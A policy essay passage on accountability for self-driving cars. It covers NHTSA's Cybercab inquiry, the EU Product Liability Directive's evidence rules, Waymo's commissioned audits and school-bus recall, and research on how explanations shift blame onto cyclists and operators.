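
Tesla replied by the 30 October deadline and asked NHTSA to keep its whole response confidential, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*. Only a 30-page guide for emergency responders was public. NHTSA's chief counsel decides such requests and can require a public version. The agency has not said that the Cybercab breaks any standard.

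All four parts of accountability exist on paper here. Tesla signed the certificate, NHTSA can compel answers, the standards are in writing, and there are fines for not answering. The fines are the same as for late crash reports. At the maximum daily rate, fines for a single unanswered question would take nearly 14 years to reach the cap. If NHTSA counted all 21 questions separately, fines for ignoring the order would reach it in about eight months.

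But even a complete, public answer would mostly be about pedals, mirrors and warning lights. No federal standard covers how closely a Cybercab may pass a cyclist or how its software weighs the cyclist's safety against the passengers' time. NHTSA is also rewriting eight standards, including those on brake pedals and mirrors, and once it finishes, the dispute over the Cybercab's missing controls could end without anyone having examined how the car drives.

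NHTSA's power over defects is more useful here because it lets the agency seek a recall if a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, even if no standard covers the fault. The agency's investigation of Avride's lane changes preceded the recall of that fleet's software. A planner that put cyclists at unreasonable risk could in principle also be defective, but investigators usually act on crashes or complaints, so they would probably learn of the problem after people had been hurt.

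States that issue permits can act faster. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash in San Francisco, while the federal criminal case took 13 months to produce an admission.

A bill in the House of Representatives, the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, would require companies to prepare a safety case for automated driving systems. According to Inside Global Tech, no federal safety rule for these systems was in force in May 2026. NHTSA could model one on the new global rules. The bill's requirement would shift the discussion from equipment such as mirrors to how the vehicle drives. A company could still base its argument on total injuries, unless Congress or NHTSA also required figures for each type of road user.

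### What an injured person can find out in court

Regulators may never ask about a particular pass. The cyclist the car hit has more reason to ask, and the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, gives her better means of doing so. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, so cars already sold stay under the old rules.

The directive treats software as a product, so the cyclist can sue the supplier of the planner as well as the carmaker. She has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but she doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

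Proving a defect inside a neural network would normally be beyond her, so the directive changes what she has to show:

1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate and must protect trade secrets, and the court can require the company to present the evidence in an understandable form.
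3. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It presumes the same if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
4. If the case is so technical that proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, she need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely. The court then presumes it.

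The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Under a rule like the one in step 3, the missing data in *Benavides v. Tesla* would have hurt Tesla's case as well as the plaintiffs'.

However, a company can disclose only what it has. If its cars never store the trajectories that the planner rejected, the court can't order the company to produce them, and their absence may not count as a failure to comply. A company might conclude that recording less is legally safer. Step 4 partly counters this incentive, because a lack of records makes proof harder, which strengthens the case for a presumption. A legal duty to keep the scores would solve the problem more directly.

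A court might treat the 3 to 1 ratio as evidence that the car lacked the safety a cyclist could expect. But the court would be deciding on compensation for one person, and if the car had also broken a traffic rule, it might not need to consider the ratio at all. A cyclist whom the same fleet passes too closely every day but never touches has suffered no damage and has no claim.

Insurers could fill part of this gap. An injured cyclist will often claim first from the car's motor insurer, which may then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. An insurer with 200 such claims against one fleet would see a pattern that no single cyclist could, and would have a financial reason to ask the court for the weights.

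### Audits that the company commissions

A company can also invite an outside audit before any regulator or court requires one. In November 2025, Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a large German testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing two Waymo programmes, one that manages its safety case and one for remote assistance, through which a car can request information from a human about an unusual situation.

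For the safety case, TÜV SÜD reviewed Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, find evidence and manage the process, and interviewed staff to see whether they followed those policies. It compared the results with guidance from an industry consortium, the AVSC, and with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for this kind of structured argument. For remote assistance, the auditors also watched the operation for several days. They confirmed that both programmes followed the guidance.

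This is worthwhile evidence that Waymo has a working procedure for arguing that its cars are safe, but a sound procedure can still produce an incomplete argument. If no claim in the safety case concerned how the planner divides risk between cyclists and passengers, the auditors could have checked every step without considering that question. Waymo's announcement doesn't mention ethical trade-offs. It also summarises the auditors' conclusions without reproducing their report or listing any shortcomings, so readers can't tell what the auditors examined or what faults, if any, they found.

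The standards also came partly from the industry. When Waymo announced an earlier TÜV SÜD review of how it works with emergency services, its head of safety best practices said that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices" (Waymo, 2024). An auditor who compares a company with guidance it helped to shape is unlikely to discover what the guidance omits. Still, it would be odd to exclude Waymo's engineers, who probably know more about the subject than anyone else.

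A recall shortly after the audit shows how much a car's behaviour can differ from a procedure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December 2025 to recall its software because of how the cars behaved around stopped school buses. The company knew of 12 citations for this between 25 September and 14 November, and of no collisions. It had already updated the software before the decision.

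The recall doesn't prove the audit wrong, because good procedures still miss faults, and a company that has them should recall its software when it finds one. But the people who issued the citations were judging the cars by what they did near children, which no one can judge by reviewing policy documents. According to the report, the board also considered how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. That comparison is fair for overall safety, but if many drivers break the rule, a fleet could match them and still expose children to a danger the law is meant to prevent.

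Three changes would make such an audit more useful to outsiders. The regulator could choose the auditor, even if the company paid. The auditor could send its full report to the regulator and publish a version that included the failures. The auditor could also be required to answer questions about particular people, such as how much risk the planner assigned to the cyclist and to the car's occupants in a random sample of 200 overtakings, and who approved the balance between them.

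European approval already works partly this way. Manufacturers pay testing firms such as TÜV SÜD for work on approvals, but the approval authority designates the firms and makes the final decision. The firms still have some reason to please the manufacturers who pay them, but they also have a reason to be strict because the authority can withdraw their designation.

### When an explanation shifts the blame

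Even a company that has to explain itself can usually choose which explanation to give. Lima and colleagues argue that explanations of algorithmic decisions can shift blame from designers to the machine, or to the people it affects. They write about algorithms in general, including those used in hiring and medicine, and about explanations that a system gives after making a decision.

Their argument about machines starts from a theory of blame. People blame someone by judging the reasons that person acted on, so software that offers reasons starts to look like something they can blame, as well as more capable and more deliberate. If a robotaxi's screen reads "I expected the cyclist to stop", the passenger may well blame the car. The same event could be described as "our engineers set the planner to ignore swerves rarer than one in a hundred", which identifies the engineers as people who can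 answer for the setting.

The people affected can end up with the blame because many explanations describe what would have changed the outcome. Suppose a car leaves a cyclist 1.1 metres and clips her when she wobbles. Both of these statements could be true:

- If she had ridden 30 centimetres nearer the kerb, the car would have missed her.
- If the company had given her injury the same weight as an occupant's, the car would have left 1.5 metres and missed her.

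An evaluator who tested either statement in a simulator would confirm it. Yet the first makes the crash look like the cyclist's doing, although she didn't know the car's settings and couldn't have changed them. Lima and colleagues stress that designers control which information people receive and can use this control to hide their own part. The choice of statement can also affect the cyclist's compensation, because a court applying the Product Liability Directive may reduce it if her own fault contributed to the injury.

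Human operators are exposed to blame in the same way. After the Tempe crash, investigators criticised both Uber and the operator, but only the operator was convicted, after pleading guilty to endangerment in 2023. She bore some responsibility, and Lima and colleagues don't claim that designers alone are always to blame. A cyclist who rides through a red light may share the fault, and a true explanation should include that.

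It is less clear how often explanations shift blame in practice. Lima and colleagues make a conceptual argument and support it with other researchers' experiments. In those experiments, people blamed AI systems, including automated vehicles, whether or not the systems gave explanations. Lima and colleagues infer that an explanation would increase the blame. Researchers could test this directly by showing several groups the same crash with the car's explanation, the engineers' explanation or none, and asking each person to divide 100 points of blame among the car, the company, the operator and the cyclist.

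Lima and colleagues argue that it matters whom the public blames, even though a court can order a company to pay but not a car. They say that public opinion influences which laws governments pass, and that people may resist a liability rule that conflicts with their sense of who was at fault.

They propose that designers prefer systems that people can read directly to systems that produce explanations afterwards. Any explanations that are still necessary shouldn't present the software as an agent, and designers should test them on the people who will receive them. The proposals also call for the law to define everyone's duties in advance, from the decision to commission a system to the investigation of its failures. The law could make several parties jointly liable for neglecting those duties.

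The first of these favours a written cost function over a learned planner, but a company that has already chosen a learned one can't easily follow it. A notice that the car has no intentions would be easy to add but would probably achieve the least, because a company could print it beneath an explanation that blames the cyclist.

Duties fixed by law are the strongest safeguard, because a company can't reassign them after a crash through how it describes what happened. A regulator could also require that whenever a company states what the cyclist or the operator could have done differently, it states which of its own settings would have prevented the injury and who approved them.
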